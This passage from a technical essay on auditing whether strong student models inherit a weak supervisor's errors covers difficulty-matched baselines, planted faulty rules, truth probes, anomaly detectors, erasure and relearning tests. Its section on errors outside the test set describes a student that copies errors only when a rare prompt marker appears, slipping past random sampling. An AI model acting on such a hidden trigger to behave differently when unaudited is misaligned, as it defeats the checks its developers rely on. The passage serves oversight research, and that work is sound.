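So far, the comparison has been with a student whose errors are spread evenly over all items. Real errors cluster on hard ones. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 audit items are hard. The supervisor can only guess on them and gets 300 wrong, and it makes its other 200 errors on the 1,400 easier items. The student gets 240 of the hard items wrong and 60 of the easier ones. Suppose also that, among items of the same difficulty, the two models' errors are unrelated. The student would then repeat

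300 × 240/600 + 200 × 60/1,400 ≈ 129

of the supervisor's errors, a rate of 26%. The baseline is now 26% instead of 15%, and only 71 of the 200 repeated errors are left to explain.

This calculation already provides one control, *matching on difficulty*, which depends on a good measure of difficulty. Burns and colleagues define a question's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that consistently answers it correctly after training on true labels. If four models of increasing size are right, wrong, right and right, the question gets the difficulty of the third model, because the second got it wrong. They also asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and built a ranking from many such comparisons. GPT-4 rated long questions as harder, although these were sometimes easier for small models because they supplied more context.

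If matching uses difficulty groups that are too broad, some questions in the hard group are still harder than others for both models, and the baseline comes out too low. If the supervisor helps define difficulty, a question counts as hard partly because the supervisor missed it. The baseline then comes out too high and hides the copying that the auditor wants to find. The models that define difficulty should therefore not include the supervisor or any model that has seen weak labels.

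Goel and colleagues checked whether difficulty was a confounder and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. However, they were studying why more capable models make more similar mistakes across 130 language models, not comparing a student with its supervisor. Their main finding was that errors overlap more as models improve, even between models from different developers. The overlap that an auditor should expect without any copying may therefore grow with each generation.

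**A student trained on correct labels.** A second copy of the strong model, trained on correct answers, shows which of the supervisor's errors the strong model would make anyway. Suppose this copy is 95% accurate and gets wrong 50 (10%) of the 500 examples the supervisor got wrong. The audited student's rate is 40%, but the 30-point difference overstates copying, because a student trained on poor labels makes more mistakes of every kind. The auditor can make the comparison fairer by training the copy on fewer correct labels until its accuracy matches the audited student's 85%. If it then gets 130 of the 500 wrong (26%), copying accounts for about 14 points of the 40.

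Goel and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison on real tasks. On items that the supervisor got wrong and the truth-trained student got right, the weakly trained students were right 71.9% of the time. The tasks had two options, so on the other 28.1% these students repeated the supervisor's error, even though their own architecture could answer the questions. On items that the supervisor got right and the truth-trained student got wrong, the weakly trained students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues argue that only knowledge passed on by the supervisor can explain those successes. But a second student trained on the truth with a different random seed would also have got some of these items right and missed some in the first group. Without that comparison, neither figure isolates what the students learned from the supervisor.

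**A student trained by a different supervisor.** The auditor trains one student on each of two equally accurate supervisors, A and B. Suppose A and B share 300 errors, and each makes another 200 of its own. The table shows how many of these errors each student repeats.

| Items | Number | Wrong answers by A's student | Wrong answers by B's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both supervisors wrong | 300 | 135 | 135 |
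| Only A wrong | 200 | 65 | 20 |
| Only B wrong | 200 | 20 | 65 |
| Neither wrong | 1,300 | 80 | 80 |

On the 200 questions that only supervisor A got wrong, A's student makes 65 mistakes and B's student makes 20. Both students answer the same questions, so the 45 extra errors came from A's labels, not from question difficulty. This is a lower bound on copying, because each student may also have copied some of the 300 errors that both supervisors made. If the supervisors are similar models, they will share most of their errors, leaving few questions for the comparison.

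The two supervisors may not be equally easy to copy even if they are equally accurate. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The results differ because the supervisors' largest error lies in a direction that the student can represent in only one of the cases. The auditor should therefore make the comparison both ways, as the table does, and preferably with more than two supervisors.

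Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer. With more options, they can choose different wrong answers, so how often their wrong answers match is further evidence of whether the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the invented audit has four options per question, and the student is wrong on 200 of the supervisor's 500 errors but chooses the supervisor's wrong option on only 140 of them. The error reproduction rate is then 28%. Error consistency is still 0.38 because it ignores which wrong option each model chose, while CAPA on the chosen answers falls to 0.34. If the two models had merely failed on the same hard questions and each picked a wrong option at random, they would match on about 67 of the 200.

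However, wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and many people and models choose the same popular misconception. CAPA's expected term ignores this because it spreads the remaining probability evenly over all wrong options. The truth-trained student is again a better baseline. If it chooses the supervisor's wrong option in half of the cases where both are wrong, the auditor should expect 100 matches in 200 such cases, not 67.

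### Planting errors to test the audit

If an audit finds no copying, either the student did not copy the supervisor's mistakes or the audit missed the copying. The auditor can tell these cases apart by running the same audit on a student that is certain to make a known error.

The "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob, are ready-made examples. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. The table lists some of the rules. Its last two columns show how well a probe trained on each name's answers separates hard questions whose correct answer is yes from those whose correct answer is no, as an AUROC averaged over models. A large drop from Alice to Bob indicates that the model learned the faulty rule.

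| Question | Bob's rule | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Yes if its longitude is above zero | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Is this review positive? | Yes if it contains a word from a list of positive words | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Contradicts if the second contains a word such as "not" | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes if it is the region's largest city | 0.93 | 0.89 |
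| Did this author write this book? | Yes if the author's first name is right | 0.64 | 0.64 |

There is little or no drop for capitals and authors, which Mallen and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty learning these rules. The rule for capitals may also agree with the truth too often to produce many errors, since a region's largest city is often its capital. An audit that found nothing wrong with those models would not have failed. The auditor has to confirm that the planted error shows up in the model's answers before drawing any conclusion.

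For a weak-to-strong audit, the planted error should reach the student the way a real one would, through its training labels. One person picks a group of questions that share a feature and replaces their weak labels with the output of a faulty rule. A student trains on the altered labels, and the same person checks that it follows the rule. Someone else, who knows neither the rule nor the group, then runs the full audit on the student. If the audit is meant to certify an erasure method, this student also has to go through the eraser.

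A smaller planted group is harder to find. Suppose the group contains 200 of the 2,000 audit items, and the rule contradicts the truth on 100 of them. A student that has learned the rule makes all 100 errors, while a student with 85% accuracy that hasn't learned it makes about 15, a difference few auditors would miss. But suppose the group has only 20 items and the rule creates 10 errors, all of which the student repeats. If the student would otherwise have repeated 75 of the supervisor's 500 errors, it now repeats 85 of 510. The rate rises from 15% to 16.7%, which is within the margin of error. The auditor would find the planted error only by computing the rate for each topic and question type, and only if one of those categories lined up with the planted group. The team can shrink the group until the audit misses the error, which establishes the smallest error that a clean result would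 exclude.

A second student, trained on correct labels with random flips, helps measure false alarms. No student can learn these flips, which are like the random errors of Burns and colleagues, so this student's error reproduction rate should be no higher than chance and difficulty explain. If the audit still finds copying, its baseline is wrong.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, since a single planted rule is probably easier to find than a real supervisor's errors. Wording can matter too. When Mallen and colleagues phrased the questions in ten or more styles instead of one, probes trained on easy questions had more trouble recovering the truth on Bob's hard ones. Planted errors should therefore vary in wording, so that the audit doesn't succeed by recognizing one template.

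### Errors outside the test set

An error reproduction rate applies only to the questions in the audit. A quirky model tested only on Alice's questions would pass every check in this section. If a student copies its supervisor only when the prompt contains a marker that appears in one in 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 2,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing no marked prompts. Even if the auditor knows the marker and the student repeats none of the supervisor's errors on 100 marked questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

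Rare markers are an extreme case. More commonly, auditors can check answers only on questions that people find manageable, while the supervisor's mistakes matter most on harder ones. Results on easy questions can carry over poorly to hard ones. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, performance over all puzzles improved, but on the hardest puzzles the models did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Results transferred better on the language tasks, where large models trained on easy examples often did well. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a weak supervisor's errors can grow drastically when the inputs differ from those in training, because confidently wrong labels destabilize the student.

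Even among questions of the same kind, the rate of copying depends on which ones the audit uses. Goel and colleagues report that their students reverted to the answers they would have given before weak training more often on unseen questions than on the training questions. An audit on the training questions would therefore probably find more copying than one on new questions, and the new questions are the better guide to how the student will behave in use.

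When nobody can check the student's answers, its internal states may help locate suspicious ones. Mallen and colleagues trained probes for the truth on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest. The best kind of probe recovered 75% of the difference between a probe that followed Bob's answers and one trained on the truth. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment on the recurrent network Mamba and a transformer of similar size. The probes again separated true from false answers on Bob's hard questions, with an AUROC above 0.7. An auditor could first send experts the unverifiable questions on which such a probe contradicts the student's answer. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's false output instead, so the choice of layer matters.

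Mallen and colleagues also tried a detector that needs no examples of wrong behavior. They fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for each new question fell from it. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. It still scored between 0.69 and 0.90 on capitals and authors, where the models hardly learned the faulty rule, so part of its score may come from detecting the change of name rather than errors. If a student copies its supervisor in ordinary prompts, without any marker, such a detector would have much less signal to use.

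## When information that is decodable but unused affects the result

If an audit finds supervisor information in a student's states, but removing it does not change the student's answers, whether that information matters depends on what the developers do next.

Information that is decodable but unused does not matter if the student is frozen and used only on the kinds of question in the audit. The student would give the same answers without the information, so its accuracy and error reproduction rate would be the same. Further erasure would not help and could reduce accuracy.

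Developers often train new output layers on a model's states, continue its training or use it on new kinds of question. Any of these can make the outputs depend on information that was previously unused.

### A new output layer

A new output layer on a frozen network is a linear probe whose predictions become the model's answers. The new layer can therefore use any information that a linear probe can decode, including information that the old layer did not use.

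Burns and colleagues found that a student's output layer can leave much of the information in its states unused. They trained a new output layer on the ground truth, using the states of a student trained on weak labels, and it was more accurate than the student's own output layer. Its 78% accuracy closed 60% of the gap between probing the pretrained model (72%) and fully fine-tuning it on the ground truth (82%), so the weak labels had made the truth easier to read linearly, even though many of them were wrong. Burns and colleagues cite a similar finding that models trained on biased data can give very biased answers while their states represent the intended concept well.

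This is encouraging because a few trusted labels may be enough to recover knowledge of the truth that the student's answers don't show. The experiment did not probe for the weak label, but the same reasoning applies to it. A new layer picks up whatever helps predict its training labels, so a layer trained on weak labels would pick up supervisor information.

To isolate the effect, suppose that a student's states encode the true answer exactly, along with a linear trace of the weak label. The old output layer uses only the true answer and is always right. Developers then fit a new layer to many weak labels. When the true answer is yes, the new layer assigns a 75% probability to the supervisor saying yes before accounting for the trace, so it switches to no only if the trace favors no by more than three to one. The table shows the result on the 2,000 audit items, assuming the trace is normally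 distributed with the same spread for both weak labels.

| Conditional AUROC of the trace | Supervisor errors repeated | Other mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.70 | 67 | 48 | 94% |
| 0.82 | 210 | 101 | 84% |
| 1.00 | 500 | 0 | 75% |

The two middle rows use the invented student's probe readings from after and before erasure. The damage grows faster than the AUROC because a faint trace seldom outweighs the supervisor's overall reliability. Partial erasure is therefore useful here even though it doesn't bring the probes down to chance.

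### When training continues

Further training on weak labels can change every layer, but unused supervisor information in the student's states lets it fit those labels sooner. Suppose the states hold the truth and the weak label, each coded +1 or −1, and the two agree on 75% of examples, so their product averages 0.5. The output layer gives the truth a weight of 1 and the weak label a weight of 0. Under squared loss, the update to each weight is proportional to the average of (weak label − output) × coordinate. This is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the weak label and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for the truth, so the first step moves weight from the truth to the weak label. If the states held no information about the weak label, the lower layers would have to learn to represent it before the output layer could use it.

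Training the student on trusted labels might stop the copying without removing the information it relied on. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in small transformers trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, which had several interchangeable rules for expanding each symbol. In one experiment, they deleted half of the rules and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the rest. The share of deleted rules in the model's output soon fell from about one half to almost zero. But its states still represented deleted rules as equivalent to the remaining ones for orders of magnitude more training. In the meantime, the model could still interpret deleted rules in its input and use them to predict what came next. The researchers saw a similar delay in a transformer pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned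 on one.

Their results also suggest that fine-tuning at a low learning rate is a poor way to erase information. The time to suppress the behavior grew in inverse proportion to the learning rate, while the time to lose the representation grew with its inverse square, so halving the learning rate would double the first and quadruple the second. With weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights, the network lost the representation sooner. None of these experiments involved a supervisor, but they make it likely that a student's error reproduction rate would fall long before probes stopped detecting supervisor information.

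Burns and colleagues fine-tuned large models to predict the text of chatbot conversations, with no information about which replies people preferred, before training them as reward models on weak labels. This unlabeled fine-tuning raised the performance gap recovered by about 10 to 20 percentage points, which they attribute to the task becoming more salient inside the model. Fine-tuning a student on text that the supervisor wrote might make the supervisor's habits more salient in the same way.

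### When the questions change

An information source can be too weak to change any answer in the audit and still determine answers on other questions. Suppose the student adds a truth signal and a trace of the weak label, and answers yes if the sum is positive. On the audit questions the truth signal is +3 or −3 and the trace is +1 or −1, so the trace never changes an answer. On harder questions the truth signal is only +0.5 or −0.5, so the trace determines every answer and the student repeats all of the supervisor's errors.

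A removal test would give a warning in this case if it recorded the student's probabilities, because removing the trace changes the student's confidence even on the audit questions. But a network can also switch a trace off completely. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, trace + marker − 1), where the marker is 1 if the prompt contains a certain feature and 0 otherwise. Without the marker, the neuron outputs 0 for both values of the trace, so removing the trace changes nothing. With the marker, it outputs 1 if the supervisor would say yes and 0 if it would say no.

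The supervisor's own answers, which students may encounter in prompts, could plausibly act as a marker that activates supervisor information. Luo and colleagues' models kept using deleted rules when those rules appeared in the preceding text. Burns and colleagues gave students a few weakly labeled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them. The students did worse than with correctly labeled examples, so at least some of the labels' faults carried over. An auditor can test for this by placing a few of the supervisor's answers, mistakes included, before each audit question. If the error reproduction rate rises more than it does in a student trained on correct labels, the prompt has probably activated supervisor information.

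### The relearning test

Probes examine a student's states, but the student's weights may also make supervisor information easy to rebuild. Researchers in *machine unlearning*, which aims to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model, test for this by retraining the model. If it regains the removed knowledge much faster than a model that never had that knowledge learns it, the removal was incomplete.

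Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, ran this test on two-layer networks. Each network learned to detect several logical clauses, such as "these four inputs are all on", and the researchers then removed one clause, comparing three methods. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause. The task-vector method subtracts the weight change that extra training on the clause would cause. Distillation trains another network to imitate the first on data without the clause. The table gives the median number of passes through the retraining data before the network again detected 80% of the clause's occurrences, with a limit of 60.

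| Removal method | Retrained on the removed clause | Retrained on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | no run recovered |

The distilled network never trained on the removed clause, so its 17 passes roughly estimate how long learning takes without retained knowledge. The edited networks needed only 7 and 10 passes. They also often recovered the clause from data that didn't contain it, and their weights moved back almost exactly along the path the removal had taken.

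However, the distilled network also failed to learn the removed clause within 60 passes when the retraining data mixed it with all the others. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the network's new way of storing the other clauses leaves little room for another. Slow relearning can therefore mean that a network is hard to retrain rather than that it lacks the information.

The test has also exposed failures in larger models. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, removed concepts such as Harry Potter from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it with four-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. RMU, an existing method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the concept, ranked first right after removal, lowering accuracy to 22.8%. But after fine-tuning on a small set of paragraphs about the concept, accuracy with existing methods returned to between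 70% and 76%. A new method that also edits the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, left accuracy at 29.1% before fine-tuning and 35% after.

Suslik and colleagues did not include a model that never knew the concept in their comparison, so some of the regained accuracy may be new learning from the fine-tuning paragraphs. Unless the embedding edit also makes new learning harder, this share is probably small, because the same fine-tuning raised accuracy to only 35% after that edit.

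*UNO* (2025) provides such a control. It removes a class of images from an image generator, retrains the generator briefly on 20 examples, and measures how much of the class returns. The control is a generator trained from scratch without that class. On the CelebA face photographs, every edited generator regained more than the control. Results differed sharply between datasets, and each came from a single run. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports the same kind of comparison for the language model Llama 2. A model retrained without the removed data was the most resistant to relearning, while knowledge removed by several older methods returned quickly.

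Retraining on data that contains nothing about the target is a stricter test. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) fine-tunes models on harmless data after unlearning and finds that the forgotten content tends to come back. Ideally, this would not happen in a model trained from scratch without that content.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that the gain from relearning is hard to interpret if two models start at different accuracies. It saves both models at every stage of unlearning, runs the attack on each saved version, and compares versions that start at nearly the same accuracy.

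An auditor can adapt the method to supervisor information as follows.

1. **Prepare a control.** As in the test for copied errors, the control is an equally accurate student trained only on correct answers. It goes through the same eraser, in case the eraser itself changes how fast a model learns.
2. **Match the starting points.** The auditor chooses versions of the two students with similar error reproduction rates.
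3. **Retrain both briefly on new weak labels.** The supervisor labels fresh questions, so that neither student can memorize its answers to the audit items. Both students receive the same questions in the same order, with the same learning rate.
4. **Measure the error reproduction rate at intervals.** The number of weak labels that each student needs to reach a chosen rate matters more than where it ends up.
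5. **Repeat with several random seeds, and with trusted labels.** If the student returns to the supervisor's errors while it trains on correct answers to unrelated questions, the weak labels in step 3 cannot be the cause.

Suppose both students in the invented case start at 26%.

| New weak labels | Erased student | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% |
| 200 | 33% | 27% |
| 400 | 38% | 29% |
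| 800 | 41% | 33% |
| 1,600 | 43% | 38% |
| 3,200 | 44% | 43% |

The erased student reaches 38% with 400 labels, while the control needs 1,600 to do the same. With 500 supervisor errors, the standard error of the nine-point difference at 400 labels is about three points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. After 3,200 labels it has almost disappeared because the control has also learned to imitate the supervisor, so an auditor who retrained for too long would have missed it.

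If the supervisor is a person, no perfect control exists, because a language model learns about people's beliefs and mistakes from its pretraining text. A control trained only on correct answers shows what the weak labels added, but not how much the strong model already knew about human error.

### Which of the supervisor's errors a student inherits

Theorists have worked out which errors pass from supervisor to student in simple models. Most of them analyze learners like a new output layer on frozen states, so their results are most relevant to that case.

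In the simplest case, the student's possible answers are the weighted sums of a fixed set of features. Its training on unlimited weak labels finds the weighted sum closest to the supervisor's answers. According to the formula of Li and Cai, the student's average squared error is then

student error = (part of the truth it cannot represent)² + (part of the supervisor's error it can represent)²

where each square is an average over inputs. The student drops the part of the supervisor's error that its features cannot express. In Li and Cai's example, a supervisor error of 5 leads to a student error of 3 or 6. One division that gives these figures is an error with squared parts of 4 and 1, only one of which the student can represent, together with 2 units that come from its inability to represent the truth fully.

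The formula also shows when erasing a feature reduces the student's error if training will continue on weak labels. Suppose developers remove one feature that is uncorrelated with the others. The student no longer inherits the supervisor's error along that feature, but it also loses the truth's component along it. Erasure therefore helps only if the supervisor's squared error along the feature is larger than the truth's squared component. In this model, developers should therefore keep supervisor information that shares a direction with much of the truth.

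Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related bound that also covers other kinds of student:

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

*Misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the weak labels, so it measures how much of the supervisor's answers the student did not copy. The bound assumes that the student could express the truth exactly, that it fits the weak labels as well as possible, and that its possible answers form a convex set (the average of any two is also possible). The student's answers are then the point in that set nearest to the supervisor's. The line from this point to the truth makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line to the supervisor, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The bound has extra error terms when there are few labels or the student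 can only approximate the truth.

A developer can measure misfit without trusted labels, but an auditor should not assume that it matches the student's gain when answers are yes or no. Charikar and colleagues found that the two matched closely in their experiments, but the invented student breaks the bound. With answers coded as 0 and 1, the supervisor's squared error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.20, so the student's error should be at most 0.05. It is 0.15. The assumptions fail because a student that can answer only yes or no doesn't have a convex set of answers, and 100 of its 400 disagreements with the supervisor are its own mistakes.

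The number of weak labels also affects inheritance. In the linear-regression model of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student beats its teacher only within a certain range of label counts, because it learns too little of the truth with too few labels and learns the teacher's noise with too many. For some data, this range has a gap in the middle. When the student has more features than the teacher, there is also a regime in which more labels always help once the student is wide enough. The paper cites a large study of distillation in language models, where adding teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage over a much less capable teacher.

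The kind of error the teacher makes also matters. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the student's error into a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on by the teacher, and error from the student's own training. In their linear model, a strong student gains by filtering out the teacher's noise. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. A student can outperform a teacher that fitted noise in its training data because its penalty was too small. If the teacher's penalty was at or above the best value, the student can't outperform it by changing only the strength of its own penalty. It can still do so with a penalty better suited to the task, such as one that shrinks unimportant features more than important ones.

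Li and Cai's results are limited to squared loss and a single linear learner, and all their experiments are synthetic. Moniri and Hassani warn that most of the theory keeps the features fixed, while Burns and colleagues obtained much larger gains when fine-tuning also changed the features. If the features change, the student may become able to represent more of the supervisor's error during training. An auditor can use the theory to decide which errors to look for first, but not to calculate how many a fine-tuned student will repeat.

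### Whether knowledge of the supervisor can help

One argument against erasing supervisor information at all is that it would take away a student's ability to discount wrong labels. A student that knows how its supervisor goes wrong could do this, just as someone who knows that a scale reads two kilograms too heavy can subtract two kilograms.

The argument is right in some cases. Suppose developers fit a new output layer on trusted labels. The student's states contain a graded, normally distributed signal of the truth. Its sign is right 85% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the supervisor's. The states may also contain the exact weak label. As in the earlier difficulty example, the supervisor guesses on 600 hard questions and makes 200 errors on the other 1,400. The best possible layer then gives these results.

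| What the new layer can use | Accuracy | Supervisor errors repeated | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth signal | 85% | 75 | 225 |
| Truth signal and weak label | 88% | 153 | 88 |
| Truth signal, weak label and difficulty | 89% | 131 | 79 |

The weak label improves accuracy because it usually settles cases correctly when the truth signal is unclear. It also doubles the number of supervisor errors that are repeated. Once the layer can identify hard questions, it can stop relying on the supervisor for them, which improves both accuracy and the error reproduction rate. Erasing the weak label would reduce the error reproduction rate from 26% to 15% but lower accuracy by more than four points. The better choice depends on whether the supervisor's errors are more harmful than other mistakes, for instance because someone could learn to exploit them.

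These gains depend on the trusted labels. If developers fitted the same layer to weak labels, it would copy the weak-label coordinate and drop to 75%. A Bayesian student would have the same problem. Suppose it compares two explanations of its training labels, that they are the truth with random errors in a quarter of cases, or that they are the answers of a supervisor it can predict exactly. Each label favors the second explanation by 0.81 bits on average, so after 25 labels the odds have shifted by a factor of about a million. The student is right about where the labels came from, but training rewards predicting the next label, and the best prediction is now the supervisor's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

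The student could instead treat each weak label as soft evidence that shifts its odds by a modest factor, and limit the total shift from all the labels. Without that limit, enough labels would still make the student imitate the supervisor, but more slowly. The right limit depends on how reliable the supervisor is, which the student can't determine from the weak labels alone.

Li and Cai give an example of how little a student can learn without trusted labels. Let *u*, *z* and *v* each be +1 or −1 at random, and suppose the student can represent *u* and *z* but not *v*. The supervisor's answer is 2*u* + *z* + *v*, so the student learns 2*u* + *z*. If the truth is ½*u* + *v*, the student is worse than its supervisor, with a squared error of 4.25 compared with 3.25. If the truth is −½*u* − *v*, the student is better, with an error of 8.25 compared with 11.25. The two cases differ only in the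 truth, so even unlimited unlabeled data could not distinguish them.

They also show that developers who know exactly how their supervisors were trained can work out part of the truth from the supervisors' answers, and need trusted labels only for the rest. This supports the argument for keeping such knowledge, although in their model the developers have it, not the student.

Experiments with language models are less conclusive. Burns and colleagues' 78% result shows that training on weak labels can make the truth more accessible, but not that knowledge of the supervisor's mistakes caused the improvement. Other results suggest that students do better when they imitate less. When the gap between the models was wide, choosing the stopping point by the true answers instead of the weak labels improved the performance gap recovered by 15 points with ordinary training, but by only about 5 with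 the confidence loss, which had already prevented much of the harm from fitting the supervisor's errors.

An experimenter could test this directly by training new output layers on the same trusted labels, with and without erasure, and comparing how accurate they are and how often they repeat the supervisor's errors. If the layer trained on the unerased states is more accurate and repeats those errors no more often than the other layer, the student's information about its supervisor is helping to discount the errors.

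### Combining the results

The table lists the patterns an audit is most likely to produce. "Above" means a probe predicts the weak label within a truth class better from the audited student than from a student trained on correct answers, and "level" means it does not. The behavior column shows whether the student repeats more supervisor errors than an equally accurate student trained on correct answers.

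| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Effect of removal | Behavior | Likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Level | Nothing to remove | No excess errors | Any residue is too small for this audit to detect | Plant a known error; run the relearning test |
| Level | Level | Nothing to remove | Excess errors | The probes missed the information, or the control is a poor match | Probe other layers and token positions; check the control |
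| Level | Above | No change | No excess errors | Unused nonlinear residue, which later training could make linear | Relearning test |
| Above | Level | Any | Any | The nonlinear probe is badly trained or has too few items | Retrain it with more data and restarts |
| Above | Above | No change, even in probabilities | No excess errors | Unused residue; harmless if the student stays frozen and the questions stay the same | Fit a new output layer; test new kinds of question |
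| Above | Above | Probabilities shift, answers do not | No excess errors | The student uses the residue, but the truth signal outweighs it | Test harder questions |
| Above | Above | No change | Excess errors | A second copy or another pathway carries the errors | Remove at all layers together; swap states between items |
| Above | Above | Fewer repeated errors, accuracy holds or rises | Excess errors | The student uses the residue to copy its supervisor | Refit the eraser within truth classes and repeat the audit |
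| Above | Above | Fewer repeated errors, accuracy falls | Excess errors | The weak label was useful evidence, or removal damaged the truth | Apply the same edit to a student trained on correct answers |
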